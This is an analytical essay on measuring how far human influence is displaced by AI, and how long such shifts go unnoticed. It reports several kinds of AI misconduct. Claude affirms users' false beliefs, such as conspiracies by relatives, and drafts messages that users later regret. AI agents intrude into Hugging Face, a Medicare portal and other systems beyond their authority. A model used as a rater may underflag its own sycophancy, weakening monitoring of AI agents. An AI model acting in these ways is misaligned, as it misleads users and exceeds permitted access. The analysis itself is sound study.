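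In its second volume, the Agency tries to answer the charge that it picked only the warnings that came true. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics claimed that regulators had acted against something harmless, and judged only four to be false alarms. This is evidence that regulators overreact less often than critics think. It doesn't show how often warnings are right, because most unfounded warnings lead to no regulation and so wouldn't be among the cases examined.

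A better method would start with the warnings. A researcher could take every hazard that British factory inspectors named in a single year, follow each one forward, and count how many proved serious and how long recognition took. This would include false alarms and avoid choosing cases with hindsight. It would still miss harms that no inspector noticed. Any history of recognised hazards also makes societies look faster at detecting change than they are, because it omits the changes with the longest lags, which nobody has recognised yet.

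## Measuring AI's influence and how long its effects go unnoticed

If surveys, newspapers and experts report no loss of human influence to AI, this is reassuring only if a separate record shows that no loss occurred. Measuring how well a society notices a change requires knowing when the change began and how large it was.

That record must come from a source independent of the people whose ability to notice changes is being measured. If a researcher listed AI-related changes that newspapers had covered, then checked how many of them newspapers had noticed, the press would score 100%. A useful record would be something like an office's log of who decided what, kept routinely since before anyone was worried.

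### Four proposed measures

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures of human influence in the economy, culture and politics, but the data for them are mostly thin. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, warns that the data infrastructure for tracking AI's impact is struggling to keep up with the technology.

One proposed measure of AI's influence is its share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital. Official national accounts have no such category. They divide income mainly between wages and profits, so an AI company's earnings are counted as its own wages and profits. International accounting rules revised in 2025 call for AI software to be shown separately within investment, but this would measure firms' spending on AI, not how much of the work AI does.

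AI's share of GDP can depend heavily on how it is defined. Suppose an insurer contributes 10 million to GDP each year: 4 million in wages for claims staff, 4 million in other wages and 2 million in profit. It then replaces the claims staff with a model that costs 0.2 million a year, and its profit rises to 5.8 million. AI's share of the 10 million is 2% if it means what the AI company earns, but 40% if it means the value of the work AI has taken over, priced at the old wages. Neither figure measures whether anyone at the insurer can still overrule the model.

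Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. Companies generally don't have to disclose this, and the US Census Bureau's surveys cover how firms use AI but not what share of their major decisions it makes. A company that wanted to report the figure would have to decide what "mainly" means. If a model narrows 300 possible takeover targets to three and the directors choose one, the company would probably count the decision as human, although the model ruled out 297 targets. They also propose tracking what AI systems spend without supervision, which might be easier because payments leave records. But banks and card companies hold those records, which don't show whether a person approved the purchase.

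Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's influence on culture by the proportion of widely consumed content that people rather than AI created. The available data are partial and come mostly from software that tries to recognise AI-made work. Deezer, a French music streaming service, reported in late 2025 that about a third of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-generated, but that they accounted for only about 0.5% of listening. The listening figure is closer to the proposed measure because it reflects what people consume rather than how many works are produced. Neither figure covers AI's influence on which works people encounter. For example, an algorithm could choose what people see in a video feed that consists entirely of human work.

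The complexity of legislation is the easiest of the four to measure, because laws are public and a computer can count their words, clauses and cross-references. Kulveit and colleagues suggest it as a proxy for whether people can still understand the law. But tax codes were hard to understand long before AI, and a ministry could use a language model to make its drafts more readable, which would improve the score while giving AI a larger part in writing the law. A law can also be simple because the complicated part is elsewhere. For example, "The agency shall pay benefits to those its system identifies as eligible" is short and clear, but the rules for deciding who is eligible are in the system.

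### Telling assistance from displacement

All four measures count how much AI does, but AI doing more is not always bad. None distinguishes AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, a problem Kulveit and colleagues leave unsolved.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, publishes an Economic Index that sorts conversations in a way that seems to help measure AI's influence. A conversation counts as augmentation if the user learns, gets feedback or works through several versions with Claude, and as automation if the user hands over the task. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that augmentation made up just over half of conversations on its Claude.ai website and app, while automation dominated among customers who connect their own software to Claude.

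But this division describes how people work with AI, not who determines the result. Someone who has AI format a bibliography gives up no important influence, while someone who discusses a divorce with a chatbot for three hours may adopt the chatbot's opinion. People can also lose a skill without losing influence. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still go wherever she wants with GPS.

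An experiment could help distinguish judges who use AI advice from judges who defer to it. Suppose a court gives judges invented case files with a sentence suggested by AI, randomly set at either 12 or 20 months. If judges shown the higher suggestion give sentences six months longer on average, the suggestion has a weight of 6/8, or 75%. That much weight may be justified if the suggestions are usually good, so the court should also include some that contradict the facts in the file. If the weight drops to 20% for those, the judges are still using their own judgment, but if it stays at 75%, the AI system is effectively setting the sentences.

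The method would probably understate displacement, since judges who know they are in an experiment are likely to read more carefully than usual. It also has to be repeated for every type of decision. Still, it measures influence itself, which none of the four proposed statistics does.

### An index of who holds power over AI

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025) proposes a composite index that would track how power is distributed among the groups that build, use and live with AI. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues want it to do for AI what V-Dem's ratings do for democracy. They argue that people can't hold the powerful to account until somebody has documented who has power over whom.

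Kim and colleagues start from political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of power, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The index would cover several dimensions of this power, including its basis, the means of exercising it, its scope and its degree. To choose the indicators, they recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

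The index does not exist yet. A standard handbook on composite indices lists ten steps, and the paper concentrates on the first, the theoretical framework. A larger problem for measuring AI's influence is that Kim and colleagues chose to have the index measure the power of people and organisations, not of algorithms. If a technology company gained power over its customers, the index should rise. If the company's own managers then began to approve whatever their AI systems recommended, the index would not necessarily change, because the company would be as powerful as before.

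They also limit the index to power that somebody exercises over somebody else, excluding the "systemic" power that comes from how a society is organised. This makes the concept more manageable, but the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe is largely systemic. Firms hand decisions to AI because their competitors do, without anyone ordering it. The index would be better at detecting a few companies taking power from everyone else than at detecting everyone losing power together.

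### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by four researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, measures something narrower in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four also co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment.

In this study, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Someone's real values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. It checks whether the assistant confirmed a doubtful belief, and whether the user asked it to make moral judgements for her or to take decisions that depended on her values.

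A small Claude model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each question. It also looked for circumstances that might make harm more likely, such as a user being in crisis or treating the assistant as an authority. Researchers saw only totals and summaries of groups of similar cases, not the conversations themselves.

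The most common of the three severe types was potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). Signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048%, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These rates are low, but the researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any of the three types was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (under 1%), which made up some 40% of use.

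The assistant mostly agreed emphatically with what users already believed, for instance that relatives and government agencies were conspiring against them, and it rarely invented claims of its own. In other conversations it wrote complete messages to users' partners or family members. Some users sent these messages and came back to say things like "it wasn't me".

Users tended to like these conversations. Claude users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and those with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three types. When users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, the share was also above average. It was well below average when they had acted against their values, probably because those transcripts often contain regret. This matters for detection because the people affected are the obvious ones to raise the alarm.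 Customer satisfaction would not have revealed the problem, and for false beliefs it would have pointed the wrong way. (The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical answer.)

The rates are rough. Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a weak test on a four-level scale, because a rater that always answered "mild" would pass it for every conversation that wasn't severe. False alarms can also inflate the rates of rare events. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, such errors would make up about two thirds of the 0.076%. The rates also miss some cases, because the first filter lost more than a tenth of the relevant conversations, and people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

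The study also reports that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so this trend is based on over 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate. The rise also appears within high-risk subjects, so a change in what people talk about cannot explain all of it, though a change in who rates conversations, or why, might. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are troubling and 400 are complaints about simple errors. If a better model halves the complaints, the share of troubling conversations rises from 5% to 6.25% (50 of 800), though their number hasn't changed. The researchers list this among several possible explanations and don't choose between them.

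The paper acknowledges that gradual disempowerment could happen without any of this. For example, a clerk who loses her job to software may fully understand her situation.

### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which measures AI's part in developing AI. It uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human involved (Raj, *AI is now building AI*, 2026). At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

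| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads (AL4) | Under 1% | 26% |
| Claude collaborates or leads (AL3 or above) | Not reported here | Over 90% |
| Fully autonomous (AL5) | None | None |

A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is the fastest documented change in any measure of AI's influence discussed so far, but counting the share of tasks that reach a threshold can exaggerate the speed of change. If most tasks were already just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised a quarter of them to that level. Average scores for each task would show whether that happened. Leading a task also doesn't mean choosing it. A researcher who decides what to investigate and rejects bad results may have more influence than one who writes every line of code.

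Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) describes the index as a prototype built from Slack messages and other internal records. Such records are a better basis than staff opinion. METR, a non-profit evaluator, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic's earlier risk report had based its conclusion about research automation mainly on a survey of 16 employees. If 16 answers split evenly, the margin of error is about 24 percentage points.

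Anthropic also published figures on supervision. In August its automated monitor checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents (programs that do tasks on their own) and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human. At that rate, people would see around 220 escalated cases in a month with a billion decisions. Staff presumably also examine a lot of agents' work as part of their jobs, so this isn't all the human oversight. It may still be the most informative number in the release, because it shows how much the company relies on AI to monitor AI.

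### When developers keep the record

Nobody outside Anthropic could have produced either measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that public tests can show what models can do but not how much they speed up AI development, and that evidence of the speedup has to come from inside companies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reaches a similar conclusion in *When AI Builds AI*, which says the existing evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases of information.

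A company that controls the release can choose which questions to ask and stop publishing when the answers become awkward. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this, and it has published unflattering findings, including the users' approval of troubling conversations. But publication is voluntary, so the series is least reliable when a company has the most to hide.

Anthropic's use of its own models as raters is a more technical problem that goodwill doesn't solve. A model that tends to agree with users' false beliefs may also be less likely to flag such agreement as a fault when it rates transcripts. Suppose the true rate of severe cases rises from 0.10% to 0.15% after a new model comes out, and the company also starts using that model as the rater. If the old rater caught 80% of cases and the new one catches 50%, the published rate falls from 0.080% to 0.075%, even though the true rate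 has risen by half.

A company can guard against this by running the old rater alongside the new one, having people rate a fresh sample each time, or using a competitor's model as a second rater. *Who's in Charge?* publishes its rating instructions, so other developers could apply the same test to their own conversations.

Outside researchers have also begun to get access. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each used about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 to study their own questions. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, misuse and accuracy, but otherwise had no say in what they published.

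The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. In nearly three quarters of conversations, people set the direction while Claude assisted, so in at least a quarter of all conversations they both delegated something consequential and directed the work.

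The researchers' independence was limited because Claude still answered every question about every conversation, and they saw only categories and percentages. The answers depend on how a question is worded, and Anthropic concedes that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The teams tested their questions on public chats that were more casual than typical Claude use, and some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories on the real data. According to Anthropic's appendix, the pilot also left out business customers and anyone who connects software directly to Claude. Banks and ministries would fall into these groups, and automation is most common among them.

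*Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests 14 measures that companies could track, drawn from experiments, staff surveys, daily operations and company structure. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than staff. This measure is crude because chip prices also affect it, but an accountant can check it from invoices and payrolls without relying on an AI model's judgment.

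### Detection lags in three incidents

Some sudden events in 2026 can be dated to the month. Intrusions in May involved Google's Gemini. In June, an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

| Event | Start | Recognition | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
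| Hugging Face intrusion (11–13 July) | 11 July | 16 July, when Hugging Face told the public | 5 days |
| The same intrusion | 11 July | 20 July, when OpenAI traced it to its own agents | 9 days |
| Access to the Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September, when the news reached the Australian government | 84 days |
| Gemini intrusions | May | Confirmation around 19 September | 111–141 days |

In the Hugging Face case, the victim knew that someone had broken in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Noticing a change and identifying its cause can therefore happen at different times. For a loss of influence to AI, identifying the cause is what matters, because people may see that an office has changed without knowing that software changed it.

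The 84 days in the Medicare case are how long it took the government to find out. They may include a period when nobody had noticed and a period when somebody had noticed but not reported it. Better monitoring would address the first and a duty to report would address the second, but we can't tell from the two dates alone how much of the delay was due to each.

As with the historical hazards, an average of such lags can be badly wrong because it leaves out incidents nobody has discovered yet. Suppose incidents happened at a steady rate from 1 January, and each had the same chance of being discovered on any given day, with an average wait of a year. By the end of September, only about 30% would be known, and their average lag would be about 80 days. A researcher who had only that figure would underestimate the true average by a factor of more than four.

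These were also about the easiest cases a society could face. An intrusion has a start date and breaks a clear rule. Hugging Face could inspect its own systems and had strong reason to find out what had happened to them, and once investigators knew where to look, computer records could confirm the answer. When staff in a planning office gradually stop questioning their software, they break no rule on any particular day, and an applicant who gets a reasonable decision has nothing to complain about. Even the easy cases took between five days and more than four months to come to light, which is a reason to expect much longer lags for this kind of drift, perhaps closer to the decades that asbestos and leaded petrol took. But the lags in the easy cases can't be used to estimate the lag for drift, because the two kinds of change are discovered in different ways.

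### Incident databases and duties to report

Once someone notices an incident, several channels can spread the news. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, collects reports of harm involving AI, mostly news articles, and groups those about the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a monitor that uses software to find and classify incidents in the world's news. These collections let engineers and regulators see that a failure in one country resembles an earlier one elsewhere, which they could seldom learn from a single news story.

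AI incident databases are a poor ground truth for measuring how well the press notices incidents, because most of their entries began as press reports. Their totals also depend on both how many incidents occur and what share of them the press covers. If the true number stays at 1,000 a year while the share covered rises from 10% to 20%, the number recorded doubles. If newspapers close and coverage falls by half, the number recorded falls too, and AI appears to have become safer.

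Legal duties to report can reveal incidents that no journalist has found. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, although the EU has postponed its main rules for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. These deadlines speed up reporting but not detection, because they run from when the company learns of the incident. A company that takes 80 days to notice an intrusion can still report it on time on day 95.

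The reporting deadline might never start to run for a gradual loss of influence, because the laws define incidents by their consequences, such as deaths, serious damage or breaches of fundamental rights. The OECD's wider definition includes a series of events that leads to harm, but somebody still has to recognise the series. If an insurer lets a model settle 50,000 claims a year, all the decisions may be lawful and most of them sensible, with none that belongs in an incident database.

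Financial reporting deals with a similar difficulty by having listed companies publish accounts on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong, so investors can watch a company's profits shrink for years before it fails. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, and Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026) that it will also let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'. Agencies and firms that use AI to make decisions about people could also publish figures on a schedule, such as how often staff overturn a recommendation.

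A regulator could then require reports of drift by fixing a baseline and a threshold in advance. Suppose officials overturn 8% of the software's recommendations in the first year, the rate falls by a tenth of its value every year, and the rule requires a report when it has halved. No single year's change would attract attention, but in the seventh year after the baseline the rate would reach 3.8% and somebody would have to explain why. The software might have improved, which the agency could check by planting mistakes in the recommendations and counting how many its officials caught.

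## Combining indicators into one score and checking it against events

An overturn rate describes one agency's officials, a press freedom score describes reporters, and a knowledge survey describes voters. To judge whether a whole society is getting better or worse at noticing change, researchers may want to combine such indicators into a composite index. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which describes ten steps, from defining what is to be measured to charting the results.

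### Building an index

The OECD advises index builders to choose components based on what they want to measure, not on which data are available, and to watch for double counting. In one European index, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. Including both gives one fact nearly double weight, unless the two measure different things.

The components then need a common scale. A simple method gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 1:

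scaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

One country with an extreme value can push the other countries' scaled values close together. If officials in four countries overturn 1%, 2%, 3% and 21% of their software's recommendations, the scaled values are 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 1. The first three countries then score almost the same, although the third country's rate is three times the first's.

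People who build these indexes often fill gaps in the data with estimates from similar countries. This is reasonable if the gaps are random, but a government's silence about its use of AI or secrecy about who owns the media may itself be a sign of low epistemic capacity.

Weights, including equal ones, are value judgements, as the OECD points out in its handbook. Index builders can ask experts to divide 100 points among the components, derive weights from correlations in the data, or give each country the weights most favourable to it. The OECD tested several methods on an index of technological achievement with eight indicators and 23 countries. Norway ranks 5th with its most favourable weights, 12th with equal weights, and 16th when experts set the weights by comparing indicators in pairs.

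A sensitivity check recalculates the index with many combinations of components, scales and weights to see how far each country's rank moves. A narrow range suggests that the ranks depend little on these choices, but it doesn't show that the index measures what it is meant to. For example, if no component covers AI's influence, every version of the index will miss it.

### Averages and chains

The rule for combining the components matters most when a society scores high on some and low on others. Suppose a society scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on three equally weighted components. The arithmetic mean, which is the sum divided by three, gives 0.67. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product, gives 0.55. A weakest-link rule uses only the lowest score, 0.2.

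| Rule | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | Lowest score rises to 0.3 | One high score rises to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Weakest link | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

With an arithmetic mean, strength in one component fully makes up for weakness in another, which is unsuitable when each step depends on the one before. Suppose a society scores 0.9 on detection, 0.9 on reporting and 0.2 on understanding, where each score is the share of changes that get through that step out of those that reached it. Only 16% of changes (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2) get through all three steps, so the arithmetic mean of 0.67 greatly overstates the share that does. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product, so it ranks societies correctly by that share, though the product itself is easier to interpret. This argument also holds if reasoning together is added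 as a fourth step.

The weakest-link rule gives 20%, an upper limit on what can get through. Raising any score other than the lowest doesn't change the result, and random measurement error tends to make the result too low. If all three true scores are 0.6 and each measurement has a random error of about 0.1, the lowest measured score will average about 0.52.

Within a single step, though, a strong source can make up for a weak one. If auditors and reporters each independently detect half of all changes, together they detect 75%. If they rely on the same AI assistant, they may miss the same changes, and the 75% could fall to 50%. The best rule for this capacity is therefore to let sources within a step substitute for each other and then multiply the steps. V-Dem's democracy formulas mix products with averages, a compromise between the two approaches.

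Multiplying only makes sense if 0 means that nothing gets through. On most existing scales, 0 just means the worst country in the sample.

There is a strong case against any single score, even one calculated with the right formula. A society that scores 0.2 for detection and one that scores 0.2 for reporting can have the same overall score, although the two failures need different remedies. Opposite changes can also cancel out. If detection improves from 0.5 to 0.75 while reporting falls from 0.6 to 0.4, their product stays at 0.3. Defenders of composite indices reply that a single number attracts more attention from the press, and therefore from politicians, than a table of indicators does. This is a good argument for an index of something that researchers already know how to measure. But most of the component measures for epistemic capacity are still missing, so it would be better to publish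 four separate scores.

### Media literacy and resilience to disinformation

The closest existing composites concern people's ability to resist false information. The Open Society Institute – Sofia's *The Media Literacy Index 2026* (2026) ranks 41 European countries from 0 to 100. Denmark, Finland, Ireland and the Netherlands share the top score of 71, and Kosovo is last with 16. The index is a weighted arithmetic mean:

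| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Press freedom scores from Freedom House and RSF | 40% |
| Reading, science and maths results of 15-year-olds in the OECD's PISA tests | 40% |
| Trust in other people | 10% |
| University enrolment | 5% |
| Online political participation | 5% |

The institute acknowledges that these indicators predict media literacy but don't measure it directly. None of them concerns AI, and they change slowly. Freedom House last published its press freedom scores in 2017, so a fifth of the 2026 index could not have changed since then. Because the index averages its indicators, Turkey scores 30 overall despite getting 0 on both measures of press freedom.

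An average can also hide clerical errors. Montenegro's overall score rose from 32 to 44 between the 2023 and 2026 editions, the largest gain of any country. The institute's data give Montenegro a PISA reading score of 459, but in the OECD's 2022 results that was the Dutch score, and Montenegro's was 405. The Netherlands is listed with New Zealand's score of 501. Luxembourg is listed with Malta's score, though it didn't take part that year. The scores appear to be shifted by one row. With the correct reading scores, Montenegro's overall score would be about 33, and the Netherlands would drop to about 65 and lose its share of first place.

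The institute compared its scores with two outcomes. People in higher-scoring countries tended to worry more that Russia's invasion of Ukraine threatened their own country, and fewer of them avoided the news. In Bulgaria 63% of people sometimes or often avoid it, compared with about 30% or less in the Nordic countries. Neither comparison is a good test of whether people can recognise a falsehood. Georgians are worried although their country scores only 20, presumably because Russia occupies part of it. People may avoid the news because their media are poor, and the index already includes media quality.

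Testing people directly would be better, and some countries have started to. OSCE's *Serbia 2025 Media Literacy Index* (2026) describes an instrument for measuring the general population's media literacy. Changes in method can distort the trend in such an index. Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog, reports that in Ukraine's equivalent, the share of people with high media literacy fell from 31% in 2022 to 9% in 2025, largely because the calculation changed.

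Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst (2020), in *Resilience to Online Disinformation*, compare 18 Western democracies on seven separate conditions rather than a single score. The conditions are polarisation, populist rhetoric, trust in news, strong public broadcasting, shared news sources, the size of the advertising market, and use of social media. Northern and western European countries and Canada form a resilient group, four southern European countries form a less resilient one, and the United States is in a group of its own.

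Humprecht and colleagues tested their framework against a survey question that asked whether people had come across completely made-up stories in the past week. The seven conditions accounted for 83% of the differences between countries, but with only 18 countries, even seven unrelated variables would account for about 41% by chance, before any adjustment for the number of variables. Two of the seven conditions were also related to the survey answers in the opposite direction to the one predicted. When they replaced the survey answers with V-Dem's expert ratings of disinformation by governments and parties, the figure fell from 83% to 40%.

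They also point out that people who believe a false story won't report having seen one. A country full of deceived people could therefore look resilient. Trust in the media is also an ambiguous indicator. *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* finds that the link between trust and resilience depends on how far governments and their allies control the media (media capture). The framework also inherits the flaw in V-Dem's question about online outlets, because the score on that question would rise if every newsroom used the same AI model.

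### The Global Health Security Index

COVID-19 tested a much larger composite, the Global Health Security Index, within months of its publication. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the index in October 2019, scoring 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their readiness for epidemics. The scores covered prevention, detection and reporting, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and general risks such as political instability. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. By the end of 2020, both had reported more COVID-19 deaths per person than most other countries.

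*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, published in September 2020, reports a weak correlation of 0.31 between the index and deaths per million people. The correlation was in the wrong direction, since better-rated countries tended to have more deaths. The study also found that higher scores did not predict earlier confirmation of a country's first case. But the date of that confirmation depends on when the virus arrived as well as on how actively the country was looking for it. A fair test of detection would measure the time from arrival to confirmation, which was rarely possible because most arrival dates were unknown.

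The index also did poorly in other early studies. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reports that it failed most of the published tests, and that several of them found more deaths or infections in countries with higher scores.

Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation between index scores and death rates in the major EU countries and Britain changed over time. It was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. By then, higher scores went with lower death rates, as the index's makers would have expected. One likely reason for the early positive correlation is that the virus first reached well-connected countries, many of which had high scores.

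Rich countries also have older populations, who were more likely to die, and they record a larger share of deaths. Suppose one country loses 1,000 people per million and records 90% of the deaths, while another loses 1,500 and records 40%. The first reports 900 and the second 600, so the country with fewer deaths appears to have more.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for both problems while holding national income constant. It reports how death rates 300 days after a country's first case differed for each extra 10% on the index:

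| Death rate used | Difference | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
| Corrected for missing deaths | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Also adjusted for age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no difference |

The final estimate narrowly favours the index. The study also used a separate set of evaluations, the Joint External Evaluation, in which the detection score was more clearly linked to lower death rates.

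Another way around poor counting is to use excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic* divides it by reported COVID-19 deaths to get an undercount ratio. The United States had about 640,000 excess deaths by early June 2021, slightly more than the about 600,000 COVID-19 deaths it had reported.

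Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, applied this measure to 59 countries. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when the researchers separated advanced economies from emerging ones, the relationship weakened and mostly lost significance. They conclude that the index mainly reflects a country's general development. Of the six categories, only early detection and general risks were significantly related to excess mortality in 2021.

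That conclusion is also uncertain. Splitting 59 countries into two groups leaves few in each. Preparedness may be one of the ways wealth saves lives, and if so, comparing only similarly rich countries hides part of the effect of preparedness. The sample also leaves out most poor countries, because they lack complete monthly death records. Jang and colleagues used the index's 2021 edition, whose makers had already seen much of the pandemic, so their result cannot show that the 2019 scores were good predictions.

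Defenders of the index can also argue that it measures what a country can do, and that leaders may not do it. This is reasonable, but it could explain away any failure of the index, like the reply that famine-stricken countries were not yet real democracies.

Undercounting would be a bigger problem for a score of how well a society notices AI's influence than it was for epidemiologists, who could fall back on a count of all deaths. Societies that were better at noticing would record more lost influence, so a valid score might correlate with more recorded losses.

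### Testing an alarm with simulated outbreaks

Epidemiologists can evaluate a disease surveillance system without waiting for a pandemic. They ask what share of real outbreaks it detects (its sensitivity, used more narrowly here than in the four tests), what share of its alarms are real (its positive predictive value), and how soon the alarms come.

The rarer a problem is, the less likely an alarm about it is to be correct, other things being equal. Suppose a region has 20 outbreaks in ten years, and its detection system catches 16 of them but also raises 24 false alarms. The system's sensitivity is 80%, and its predictive value is 40% (16 of 40 alarms). In a region with only five outbreaks, a system with the same sensitivity would catch four, and with the same 24 false alarms its predictive value would be 14% (4 of 28 alarms).

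Real outbreaks are often too few, and their starting dates too uncertain, to measure any of this well, so researchers add simulated outbreaks to real data. They take a hospital's daily record of visits, insert extra patients from a chosen date, and see whether and when the system raises an alarm. The real record includes the weekends, holidays and flu seasons that make detection difficult, and the researchers know exactly what they added.

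The method also shows which kinds of outbreak a system misses. Suppose a hospital has 100 visits on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10, and the system raises an alarm above 130. If 40 extra patients arrive on one day, the system has an 84% chance of detecting them. If the same 40 are spread over ten days, the chance is about 5%. An analyst who tested only sudden outbreaks would think the system was good.

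### A test for noticing AI's influence

Researchers could run a similar test on a society using changes that public agencies already plan to make. Suppose 40 agencies agree to record when they give AI a larger part in their decisions and to measure how much their officials still affect the outcome. An independent auditor checks these records, seals them for three years, and confirms that 40 other agencies have made no such change. Meanwhile, researchers collect dated claims about all 80 agencies from newspapers, unions, inspectors and surveys of applicants.

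When the auditor opens the records, the researchers can score each audience separately. If newspapers reported a change at 16 agencies and were right about ten, they caught 10 of the 40 real changes, a sensitivity of 25% with a margin of error of about 13 points. Their predictive value is 63%, because 10 of their 16 reports were right. Those ten reports might come an average of 14 months after the change, but as with the AI incidents, that average leaves out the changes still unnoticed. Because newspapers missed 30 of the 40 changes, the median lag is longer than the study could measure.

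A cheaper version would resemble a simulated outbreak. Researchers could take several years of real agency records, such as minutes spent on each file, complaints and overturn rates, and alter half of them to simulate a slow decline in officials' influence. Auditors, journalists and citizens would then try to identify the altered records, some with an AI assistant and some without. This would show how large a decline has to be before people spot it. It would also test the assistant's independence, since it might help with most records but miss declines involving software from its own developer.

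Both tests would probably make society look more capable than it is. Agencies that volunteer are likely to be unusually open, and people who know that some records contain a decline will look harder than they normally would. Researchers can also add only the kinds of decline they have thought of. Neither test could reproduce a change that affects the whole country at once, in which newspapers and auditors come to depend on AI along with everyone else.

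Planting false stories in newspapers or false figures in official statistics would be a bad idea, even though it would be more realistic. It would mislead people who rely on them and, once discovered, give the public a reason to dismiss the next real warning. Even the sealed records raise an ethical problem, because applicants may have a right to know that AI helped to decide their case. The seal should cover only the researchers' collection of dates, not any notice the law requires, and the auditor should be free to break it if a change is harming people.

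### Rewarding governments for a score

A score that works well as a measurement may stop working once governments gain from raising it. The World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking, which compared business regulations, is a well-documented example. India aimed to reach the top 50 and rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. Some of its reforms were real, but the ranking covered only Delhi and Mumbai, so a government that wanted a better rank had little reason to make reforms elsewhere. In 2021 investigators hired by the Bank found that its staff had altered data under pressure from senior managers, raising China from 85th to 78th in the 2018 edition. The Bank then abandoned the ranking.

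The formula affects what governments try to improve. With an arithmetic mean, raising any indicator by 0.1 adds the same amount to the overall score, so a government will improve whichever is cheapest. With a geometric mean, the society that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gains about four times as much from raising its lowest score by 0.1 as from raising one of the others by 0.1. The OECD recommends considering this incentive when choosing a formula. But a geometric mean doesn't help if the government can raise its lowest score without improving what that score measures.

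Measures of AI's influence would be easy to manipulate. An agency rewarded for a high overturn rate could tell officials to reject every tenth recommendation, and one rewarded for informing applicants could put the same vague notice on every letter. Planting errors in some files makes manipulation harder, because the easiest way to catch the errors is to read the files. An agency could still cheat if it learned which files contained the errors.

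Governments can also suffer for noticing a problem. South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. An agency that honestly recorded its growing reliance on AI might attract criticism that a more secretive one would escape. If a ministry cut the budgets of agencies whose sealed records looked bad, agencies would probably record fewer problems the next time, even if nothing had improved.
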